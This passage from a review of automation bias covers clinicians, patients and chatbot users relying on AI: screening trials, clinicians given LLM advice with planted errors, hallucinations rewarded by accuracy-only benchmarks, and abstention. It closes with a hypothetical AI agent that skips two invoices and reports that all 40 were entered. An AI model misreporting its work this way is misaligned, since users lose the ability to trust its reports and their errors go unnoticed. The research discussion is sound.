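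The way a programme uses AI can also limit over-reliance. In MASAI, a second radiologist read the examinations most likely to show cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, used AI as an independent third reader and hid its results from the two radiologists while they read. A missing AI flag therefore could not influence their readings. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This design gives up the help that marks provide during the search, and it saves less work if two people still read every image.

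Less experienced radiologists may benefit most from correct AI suggestions but also be most at risk from wrong ones. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes two radiologists who commented on an AI-supported screening programme in ordinary practice. They wrote that it raised general radiologists to the level of breast specialists. Radiologists with less expertise find good suggestions valuable because of what they don't know, which also makes wrong suggestions harder for them to spot.

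The trials don't show what happens after years of using AI. The radiologists in MASAI learned their skills without it, but future radiologists may learn with it. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. After AI came into routine use, doctors found an adenoma in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study only compared the periods before and after, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. But if doctors do lose skill this way, they will become less able to catch the AI's misses, and a trial that starts with experienced radiologists will underestimate the problem.

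A larger trial could narrow the remaining uncertainty about missed cancers. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years. If the trial divides them equally and compares interval cancers as MASAI did, its confidence interval should be about two and a half times narrower than MASAI's. It could then detect a much smaller increase in missed cancers than the 18% that MASAI could not rule out.

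## Wrong advice from language models to doctors and nurses

A doctor who asks a language model such as ChatGPT for a diagnosis gets a written argument. To check it, the doctor has to compare each step with the patient's history, the test results and their own knowledge, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's mark on an X-ray can look at the marked spot. Researchers have tested how doctors and nurses handle wrong advice from language models, mostly with vignettes (short written descriptions of invented patients).

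### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference works. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for subtle, clinically significant errors that a trained doctor could still identify.

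According to the trial's registration, also titled *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, listing findings that supported or opposed each one, choosing the best diagnosis and proposing next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Difference after statistical adjustment |
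|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If accuracy on the other three was unaffected, the unadjusted loss on the flawed vignettes was twice as large, with the accuracy of the top diagnosis falling from about 90% to 62%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never saw the errors. If those doctors were unaffected, accuracy on the flawed vignettes fell by about 41 points among those who did consult it.

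But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of this loss may come from the lack of correct advice. If doctors working alone would have made the right top diagnosis in 75% of the three flawed vignettes, then correct advice would have raised accuracy by about 15 points and wrong advice would have lowered it by about 13. Only those 13 points would be over-reliance. The trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it can't show how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with no AI.

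Every participant had taken the course, so the result doesn't show that training is useless. Untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial was also a little smaller than planned, with 22 doctors in each group instead of 25, and the results first appeared as a preprint, before peer review.

### Half of the wrong recommendations accepted

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject an AI's diagnosis and recommendation in 21 vignettes. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost 10 points accordingly.

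Participants accepted half of the 748 wrong recommendations (374) and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. (Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations.) Their decisions were right 66% of the time, while rejecting everything would have been right 52% of the time, so they could partly tell good advice from bad. But they accepted 66% of the recommendations when only 48% were correct, even though the feedback kept showing them how often the AI was wrong.

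Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted each recommendation, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. They rated wrong recommendations about 0.77 points lower on average, before they knew these were wrong. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that people who trust bad advice less don't necessarily reject it.

That conclusion is true, but the averages don't require anyone to have accepted advice they distrusted. Participants accepted 83.5% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, a difference of 33.5 percentage points. If they simply rated everything they accepted 2.3 points higher than everything they rejected, the average difference in trust would be

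0.335 × 2.3 ≈ 0.77

which is what the study found. Many participants may have believed the wrong advice entirely, while others saw through it and pulled the average down. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't show whether people recognised errors before accepting them. To find out, someone would have to compare each person's rating with the same person's decision. If people accept advice they already doubt, a warning that adds more doubt may achieve little.

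### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite. In their experiment, 223 dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" (0) to "definitely malign" (100). They then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate. It was wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

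The dermatologists resisted the AI's errors largely because they seldom changed their answers, whether the AI was right or wrong. They switched to a right answer in only 10% of cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right, and they kept their answer in 86% of cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, from roughly 64% to 65%, although copying the AI every time would have given 79%.

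The contrast with the nurses is smaller than it looks, because the two studies count different things. These are the 1,115 cases in which the AI misled or could have misled a dermatologist:

| First answer | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 543 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 |

The dermatologists ended up wrong in 625 of these cases, or 56%, but in 543 of the 625 they had already been wrong before seeing the AI's answer. Counting every accepted error as over-reliance could make them look slightly worse than the nurses. The 56% is an upper limit, because Küper and colleagues also counted answers near the middle of the slider as wrong. Choudhury and colleagues didn't record a first answer, so some of the 374 wrong recommendations that their participants accepted may also match mistakes they would have made alone.

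The slider also allowed small shifts towards the AI's answer that did not change the diagnosis. For example, if a dermatologist moved from 30 to 38 after the AI suggested 80, the answer still counted as benign. A nurse who could only accept or reject the AI's advice could not make a partial adjustment.

Apart from these differences in measurement, expertise is probably the most important factor. Dermatologists regularly assess skin lesions, and the more experienced ones in the study relied on the AI less. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study with general practitioners, also used skin lesions. When the AI was wrong, the general practitioners' share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, compared with about 7 among the dermatologists, and they became more confident. The nurses were even further from their usual work, since Choudhury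 and colleagues did not intend to test whether they could diagnose patients on their own. In the checking formula from the first section, d, the chance of catching an error, depends on both what the user knows and what the screen shows.

The timing of the AI's answer also matters. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, while the nurses saw the patient and the recommendation together. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when they came first.

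A written error may also be more plausible than a wrong score on a slider. "Eighty-three per cent malignant" comes with no argument, so a dermatologist who thinks a mole is harmless has little reason to change their mind. A language model can explain why a patient's chest pain fits a blocked artery in the lung, and each finding it mentions may be accurate even if the conclusion is wrong. Such an explanation seems likely to cause over-reliance, but Sánchez reviewed the research on AI and clinical reasoning and found no study that directly tested whether fluent wording makes automation bias worse.

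Time pressure seems to have mattered less. Half of Choudhury and colleagues' participants had 45 seconds for each vignette, and the others had no time limit. Both groups accepted about half of the wrong recommendations, but they saw different vignettes, so the comparison is weak.

Doctors don't always follow written advice, either. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning on vignettes, even though the model did well by itself. Like the dermatologists, those physicians made little use of the good answers available to them.

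### Outcomes that contradict the AI

In practice, doctors have to judge whether an AI was right by whether the patient gets better, because nobody tells them after each case. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors can learn in this way that an AI is wrong.

Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, since the treatment had the same effect on both groups. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the treatment and then learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

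| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

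The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless treatment had a substantial effect.

Part of the explanation is that following a label can make it look right. In the first experiment, physicians treated about 27 of the 30 patients with the "high sensitivity" label but only about 17 of the other 30. At the recovery rates in the table, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover. A physician who compared the two groups would see the AI's prediction come true. To see the error, the physician would have to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in both groups.

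Even with that comparison, no physician could rule out that the label was partly right. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone often produces a difference of 14 percentage points between the recovery rates. The ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. Each physician saw roughly 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and the two groups recovered equally often. Chance could make a useless treatment look slightly effective, but it can't explain average ratings of 47 and 68.

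Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had not been told whether the AI had been validated. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This defence works better for the decision to treat than for the final ratings, in which physicians were supposed to report what they had observed. Still, the task was much simpler than real care, where a doctor also knows the patient's history and has more than two options.

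The physicians had to keep every count in their heads. A small table of how many treated and untreated patients had recovered under each label would have shown them the contradiction. Hospitals could produce such tables from their records, but the comparison would need more care than in the experiment because real patients who get a treatment usually differ from those who don't.

### Coloured signals in a trial and in Kenyan clinics

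If users can't easily find errors themselves, the system can point out the answers that most need checking. The group behind the trial in Pakistan tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), another preprint. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

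Physicians who saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two signals, but physicians could identify the three recommendations to doubt only from the traffic light.

Planted errors are an easy test for such a signal, because the researchers added them to ChatGPT's text and there was no particular reason to expect the three rating models to share them. Language models learn from much of the same material, so the rating models may approve a real error that comes from a shared misconception.

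Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has used coloured signals with real patients. Its tool, AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background of the electronic patient record. An earlier version waited for clinicians to ask it for help. The later version checks the record at set points in a visit, for example after the clinician has entered a diagnosis, and shows one of three signals:

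| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | May open the comment or ignore it |
| Red | A possible danger to the patient | Must read the comment before going on |

This design addresses the risks that clinicians will ignore AI Consult or rely on it too much. Only red signals interrupt them, because clinicians who get a pop-up at every step learn to click it away. AI Consult comments on what they have already written, because they may accept a ready-made diagnosis without thinking. They can keep their decision even after a red signal.

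*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool across 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a random sample of visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These clinicians also triggered fewer red signals as the study went on, which suggests that they were learning from the tool's comments and not just correcting individual mistakes. About 4% of patients in each group later reported that they were no better, with no statistically significant difference between the groups.

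Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, so both had an interest in the result. The reviewers judged care from the written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more complete notes could improve the ratings more than it improves care. Penda used coaching and feedback to get clinicians to use the tool, so a clinic that only installs it may see less benefit.

The fall in errors measures the net effect of good and bad advice, as the screening trials in the previous section did. It doesn't show how often clinicians followed a wrong comment, or how often a green signal reassured them about a wrong plan. A green signal is equivalent to an alarm that stays silent, but clinicians form their own view before they see it, and the study described by Columbia DBMI suggests that this protects them.

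### One recommendation or a list of options

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that supports a health professional's decisions if it meets four criteria. Among other things, the software must offer recommendations to the professional and let them independently review the basis for those recommendations instead of relying primarily on the software.

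Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, software that listed several suitable drugs for a patient with high blood pressure could be exempt from regulation as a medical device, but software that told the doctor to prescribe one particular drug was generally a device, which the FDA could require the maker to submit for review. The FDA based this distinction on automation bias. It argued that people are more likely to over-rely on software that gives them one selected answer than on software that gives them a list, and that this risk grows when they have little time.

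The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. Under the revised guidance, it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This removes the incentive the old rule gave developers to add worse alternatives to a correct answer.

The exception allows software to present a single answer when only one option exists, but software that has overlooked the other options will also present a single answer, and the two cases look the same on the screen. The doctor can tell them apart only by checking the basis for the recommendation, so the exception makes the criterion of independent review more important.

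The reasoning behind the original rule is plausible, but none of the experiments with doctors and nurses described here compared a single recommendation with a list. Choudhury and colleagues, for example, gave participants only one recommendation to accept or reject. Having to choose from a list may make users think, but a list also takes longer to check and can lead them to assume that it must contain the right answer.

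A list helps only if users choose well from it. Suppose a model's first diagnosis is right in 70% of cases and the right diagnosis is among its first five in 90%. A doctor who always accepts the first diagnosis is right 70% of the time. A doctor who always picks from the list does better only if

0.9 × q > 0.7

where q is the chance of picking the right diagnosis when it is there. The doctor therefore has to choose correctly at least 78% of the time. A specialist might well manage this, but a tired junior doctor might do better with the single answer, even while accepting every one of its errors.

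### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classes many medical AI systems as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also give the organisation using the system instructions that describe its accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm.

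Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of it, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

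An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as triaging emergency patients, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The experiments only partly support Article 13. Küper and colleagues told the dermatologists how accurate the AI was, but the dermatologists still relied on it far less than its accuracy warranted. An overall accuracy figure can help a hospital decide whether to buy a system, but a doctor can't use it to identify which answer is wrong. The traffic light in the later preprint did show doctors which answer was wrong, but Article 13 does not require a signal for each case.

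The right to disregard the output, one of the main safeguards in Article 14, may be necessary but is clearly not sufficient. The doctors in Pakistan could ignore ChatGPT, the nurses could reject any recommendation, and the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study could treat whomever they chose, yet wrong output influenced all three groups. There is less evidence on whether awareness of automation bias helps. The doctors in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, so nobody knows how much the training protected them.

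Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 healthcare studies and found that they often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them. A provider could test compliance with Article 14 much as Qazi and colleagues tested doctors, by planting errors in a system's advice and counting how many its users catch. Adding a group that works without the system would show how many of the users' remaining errors the advice caused.

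## Chatbots that answer when they do not know

The researchers in Pakistan added errors to ChatGPT's advice, but language models also produce plausible false statements on their own, which developers call hallucinations. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked a model called Step 3.5 Flash what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. It replied that she drives a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car is a notable part of her practical and resourceful character. In the film she drives a blue Toyota Aygo.

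A hallucination can be as fluent, confident and coherent as a true answer, as Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how users detect such errors. The failure is therefore silent. The Royal Majesty's receiver at least displayed the letters "DR", but the reply about the Fiat contains no sign of trouble. Someone who remembers the film may notice the mistake, but people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know.

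### Why guessing pays

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In such text, "Monica drives a" almost always precedes the name of a vehicle and almost never "I don't know", so a model that has learned nothing about Monica's car can still complete the sentence with a vehicle. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this stage of training creates statistical pressure to hallucinate. Their earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), relates this to classification, arguing that a model that can't distinguish false statements from true ones will produce some false ones.

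Later training could teach the model to decline questions it can't answer, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first declines the remaining 40. The second guesses on them and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. On a test that counts only right answers, the second model scores higher, 64 to 60.

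A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and declining scores 0, a guess pays only when

g > k / (1 + k)

where g is the chance that the guess is right. Without a penalty, any guess pays. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, g has to be above 50%, and if it costs 3 points, above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to change the scoring of the main existing tests, because developers will keep optimising for these even if someone adds a separate test for hallucinations.

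OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of this research, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. That is true, but a model that declines whenever its chance of being right is below 75% will withhold many right answers, just as a higher alarm threshold causes more misses. The model also needs a good estimate of its chance of being right.

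### How often models guess

Good public figures on how often the latest models guess are hard to find. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates on the AA-Omniscience knowledge test for three models that were recent in mid-2026: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and the site misinterprets them. It divides GPT-5.5's hallucination rate by its 57% accuracy and concludes that the model gives 1.51 false answers for every right one, which is impossible because at most 43% of the answers can be wrong if 57% are right.

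The two percentages are consistent only if the hallucination rate excludes questions the model got right. In that case, GPT-5.5 would answer 57 of 100 questions correctly, give false answers to about 37 and decline about 6. If the rates are accurate, the differences between the models suggest developers have considerable control over how often a model guesses.

In July 2026 Marcoccia and colleagues also put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were often right on the easier questions, but all three answered incorrectly about Monica's vehicle, and none replied that it didn't know. GPT-5.5 said she had a scooter, Gemini said she had no car of her own, and Claude named the wrong Toyota.

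One question is little evidence of how often these models guess, but it does suggest that users can check an answer by asking several models the same question. If the answers conflict, at least some of them are wrong. Agreement is less informative, since the models may share an error.

### Six questions about films

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether access to a chatbot makes users less willing to say "I don't know". Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film or the hairstyle of a character in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so that the chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. Participants typed their answers and could always decline to answer.

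In the first experiment, 314 people either worked alone or could put each question to the chatbot. Those working alone declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those with the chatbot. The chatbot failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers from the same model. In the repeat, people working alone declined 44% of the time and those with the recorded answers 3%.

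The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. In the groups with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing.

| Experiment | How AI advice appeared | Money at stake | Declined, without AI / with AI | Right, without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people) | On request | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| | | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
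| 3 (843 people) | On request | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| | | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | Automatically | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| | | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Across the groups without money at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The chatbot's wrong answers must have replaced some right ones, because people would have scored higher if they had used it only for questions they couldn't answer themselves. The chatbot also made people more confident. In the second experiment, average confidence without money at stake was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

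The fourth experiment most closely resembles a search engine that puts an AI summary above its results. The advice appeared beside every question whether or not participants wanted it, and participants with AI still almost never answered "I don't know". This rules out the explanation that people avoided that response because they had chosen to ask the chatbot and felt committed to its answer.

Putting money at stake helped somewhat. In the third experiment, which reminded participants of the payments at every question, people asked for advice on an average of 4.5 questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it wasn't. With money at stake, they also declined to answer slightly more often and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

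Even with money at stake, most people with AI answered when they should have declined. By the formula above, when the penalty equals the reward, answering is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. In the third experiment, people without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, and lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents, though they could have lost nothing by declining every question.

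### Why these figures do not measure everyday harm

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the chatbot got wrong, so their results show how people respond to wrong answers, but not how often they receive them. Chatbots usually answer questions about famous films correctly, so someone who asks one about such a film and gives its answer will usually do better than someone who says "I don't know." The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

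They argue that people's behaviour can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. In Fok and Weld's terms, they are grading reliance by its outcome. But nobody told participants that the questions were traps, and most people have probably found chatbots fairly reliable on films. Given what they knew, participants who trusted the chatbot may have made a reasonable choice.

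Participants without money at stake also had no reason to decline to answer, since a wrong answer wasn't penalized. The same is true of a language model on a test that counts only right answers. A guess also had some chance of being marked correct, because the researchers accepted green, brown or blue for the turtle.

Some people who declined may have just wanted to finish quickly. Marcoccia and colleagues counted blank answers and random typing as declining, along with "I don't know". An impatient participant without AI might leave the box empty, while one with AI could copy its answer just as fast. This would exaggerate AI's effect on people's judgement of what they know, although the effect persisted when participants had a financial incentive to take care.

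Fluent false answers cause harm outside the laboratory. Blanchard and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website. Courts have also penalised lawyers for submitting documents with citations that an AI had invented. These cases show that people sometimes fail to check a chatbot's answers, but not how often, and Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of users in real settings.

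### When the chatbot is right half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the University of Pennsylvania, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested a chatbot that gave both right and wrong answers, using puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs 1 dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

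In the first of three experiments, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Those participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
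|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The columns for the chatbot include puzzles on which participants didn't consult it.

The figure of 79.8% overstates the influence of the wrong answers, because people tend to make the same errors by themselves. The table allows a rough estimate of the real influence. If participants solved 45.8% of the puzzles on which they didn't consult the chatbot, like the group without one, they must have solved about 19% of those on which it gave them a wrong answer. The wrong answers then lowered their success rate by about 27 percentage points. Even without the chatbot, they would have made most of the other errors they accepted. The same assumption gives a success rate of 92% when the chatbot gave them a right answer. This is almost exactly the share of right answers they followed, so the assumption seems reasonable.

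Access to the chatbot slightly improved results overall. If it is right half the time, people with access solve about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% without it. With a chatbot that is right in a share a of the cases, access helps if

31.5 + a × (71.0 − 31.5) > 45.8

so a has to be above about 36%, assuming people follow it as readily as they did here. Over-reliance on wrong answers can therefore be severe even when access to the system does more good than harm, as in mammography screening.

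Participants with the chatbot were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly when more of its answers were wrong. Those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer without thinking the problem through. The data can't quite show that, because some people may have worked out the tempting wrong answer themselves and then taken the chatbot's agreement as support for it.

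In another of the experiments, some of the 450 participants earned money for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, while the other participants rejected 20%. But the rewards and feedback also improved their unaided work. The participants who received them solved 64% of puzzles without the chatbot and 46% when it was wrong, a loss of 18 or 19 points. The other participants solved 42% and 31%, a loss of about 12 points. The rewards and feedback therefore didn't reduce the damage that access to a wrong chatbot did relative to working alone.

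### A system that sometimes declines

An obvious remedy is to build systems that decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong, but this could also change how users treat the answers they do get. Users might trust those answers more because they seem to have been screened, or lose patience with a system that often fails to help.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group received advice on every decision. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of decisions 3 to 6, and knew from the start that the AI would advise selectively.

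On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that differed from the participant's choice in both groups. The researchers counted how often people switched to it:

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Having the AI sometimes decline to answer made self-rated experts more willing to accept the answers it did give. The others became slightly less willing, which may be due to chance, but the difference in how the two groups responded to the AI declining was statistically significant. Weighted by group size, overall acceptance was about 64% whether or not the AI sometimes declined, so the average alone would have shown no effect.

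The gain among self-rated experts seems to come from preventing a decline in how often they accepted advice when their first choice was poor. With an AI that always advised, their acceptance rate in these cases fell from 57% early on to 41% later. With the selective AI, it rose from 61% to 67%. These percentages are based on few decisions.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort, since self-rated experts found the selective AI less tiring. But they estimate that lower effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Another possible explanation is that the AI that always advised annoyed people who had already chosen well. On two decisions, it recommended one good option to people who may already have chosen the other. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but they had few self-rated experts to test this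 on.

The experiment doesn't show whether declining reduces over-reliance. The advice was always right, so participants had no errors to accept. The AI also declined at random instead of when it was uncertain. This design sensibly isolated the users' response, but the practical value of declining depends on which answers the system withholds.

Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 70% of the wrong ones, or 14. If the chatbot declines 15 of the questions, including 12 that it would have got wrong, only 8 wrong answers remain. Even a user who accepts all 8 accepts fewer wrong answers than before. If the chatbot declines 15 questions at random, about 17 wrong answers remain. A user who now trusts it more and accepts 85% of those accepts 14 or 15, so the chatbot is less helpful and the user still accepts about as many wrong answers as before.

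Declining can also create a new silent failure. A user who has seen a chatbot decline difficult questions may reasonably conclude that it has checked every answer it gives, which lowers the believed chance of error in the checking formula from the first section. If the chatbot misses some of its own errors, those wrong answers then look more reliable than before.

The first experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues gives a small hint that a system that declines to answer makes users more willing to decline too. People with AI declined 6% of the time in that experiment, where the chatbot failed to respond to a tenth of requests, and 3% of the time in the replication, where it always answered. If people who got no response behaved like those without AI, the failures alone would explain the difference. But the two experiments had different participants, and a failed request isn't the same as an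 explicit "I don't know".

### Judging before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have users form their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 student teachers at a Chinese university. In each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading AI advice treated this silence as a lack of engagement and suggested calling on pupils at random.

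One group chose a plan and a reason before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise both. Another saw the recommendation together with the scenario. Half of the recommendations were misleading. A panel of experts had decided which plan and reason were best, and Yan counted an answer as right only if both matched:

| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
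| Right, with misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |

When the advice was misleading, students who judged first did about as well as a third group without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse. One possible explanation is that choosing a plan first made it easier for students to notice where the advice conflicted with the scenario, but Yan did not measure what they were thinking.

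Judging first could also make people cling to their own mistakes, like the dermatologists who rarely changed their answers. When the advice was good, judging first lost only one percentage point, but the experiment was small, and the confidence interval includes a loss of roughly 12 points. The size of this loss matters because most advice from a useful system is good. If judging first gains 16 points when the advice is misleading and loses 1 point when it is good, it helps overall as long as more than about 6% of the advice is misleading. If it loses 12 points when the advice is good, more than 40% of the advice would have to be misleading.

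The study has other limits. Yan did not register the analysis in advance, and all the students came from one university. The experts' answer is only the best reading of a short scenario, whereas a real teacher could talk to the quiet pupil.

Most experiments on over-reliance have people answer before they see the AI's advice, so this result suggests that their estimates are too low for workplaces where the advice appears straight away. This remedy would also be hard to apply to AI summaries above search results, since users see the answer before they have time to think.

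### Agents that report unfinished work as done

Judging first helps little when a user hands a whole task to an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, such as editing files or filling in forms, and sees a report at the end. Suppose an agent has to enter 40 invoices into an accounting system, skips two that it can't read and reports, "All 40 invoices entered." This is a fluent false answer about the agent's own work, and it looks the same as a true one. A user who then files the invoices away makes an error of omission, and may learn of it only when a supplier complains.

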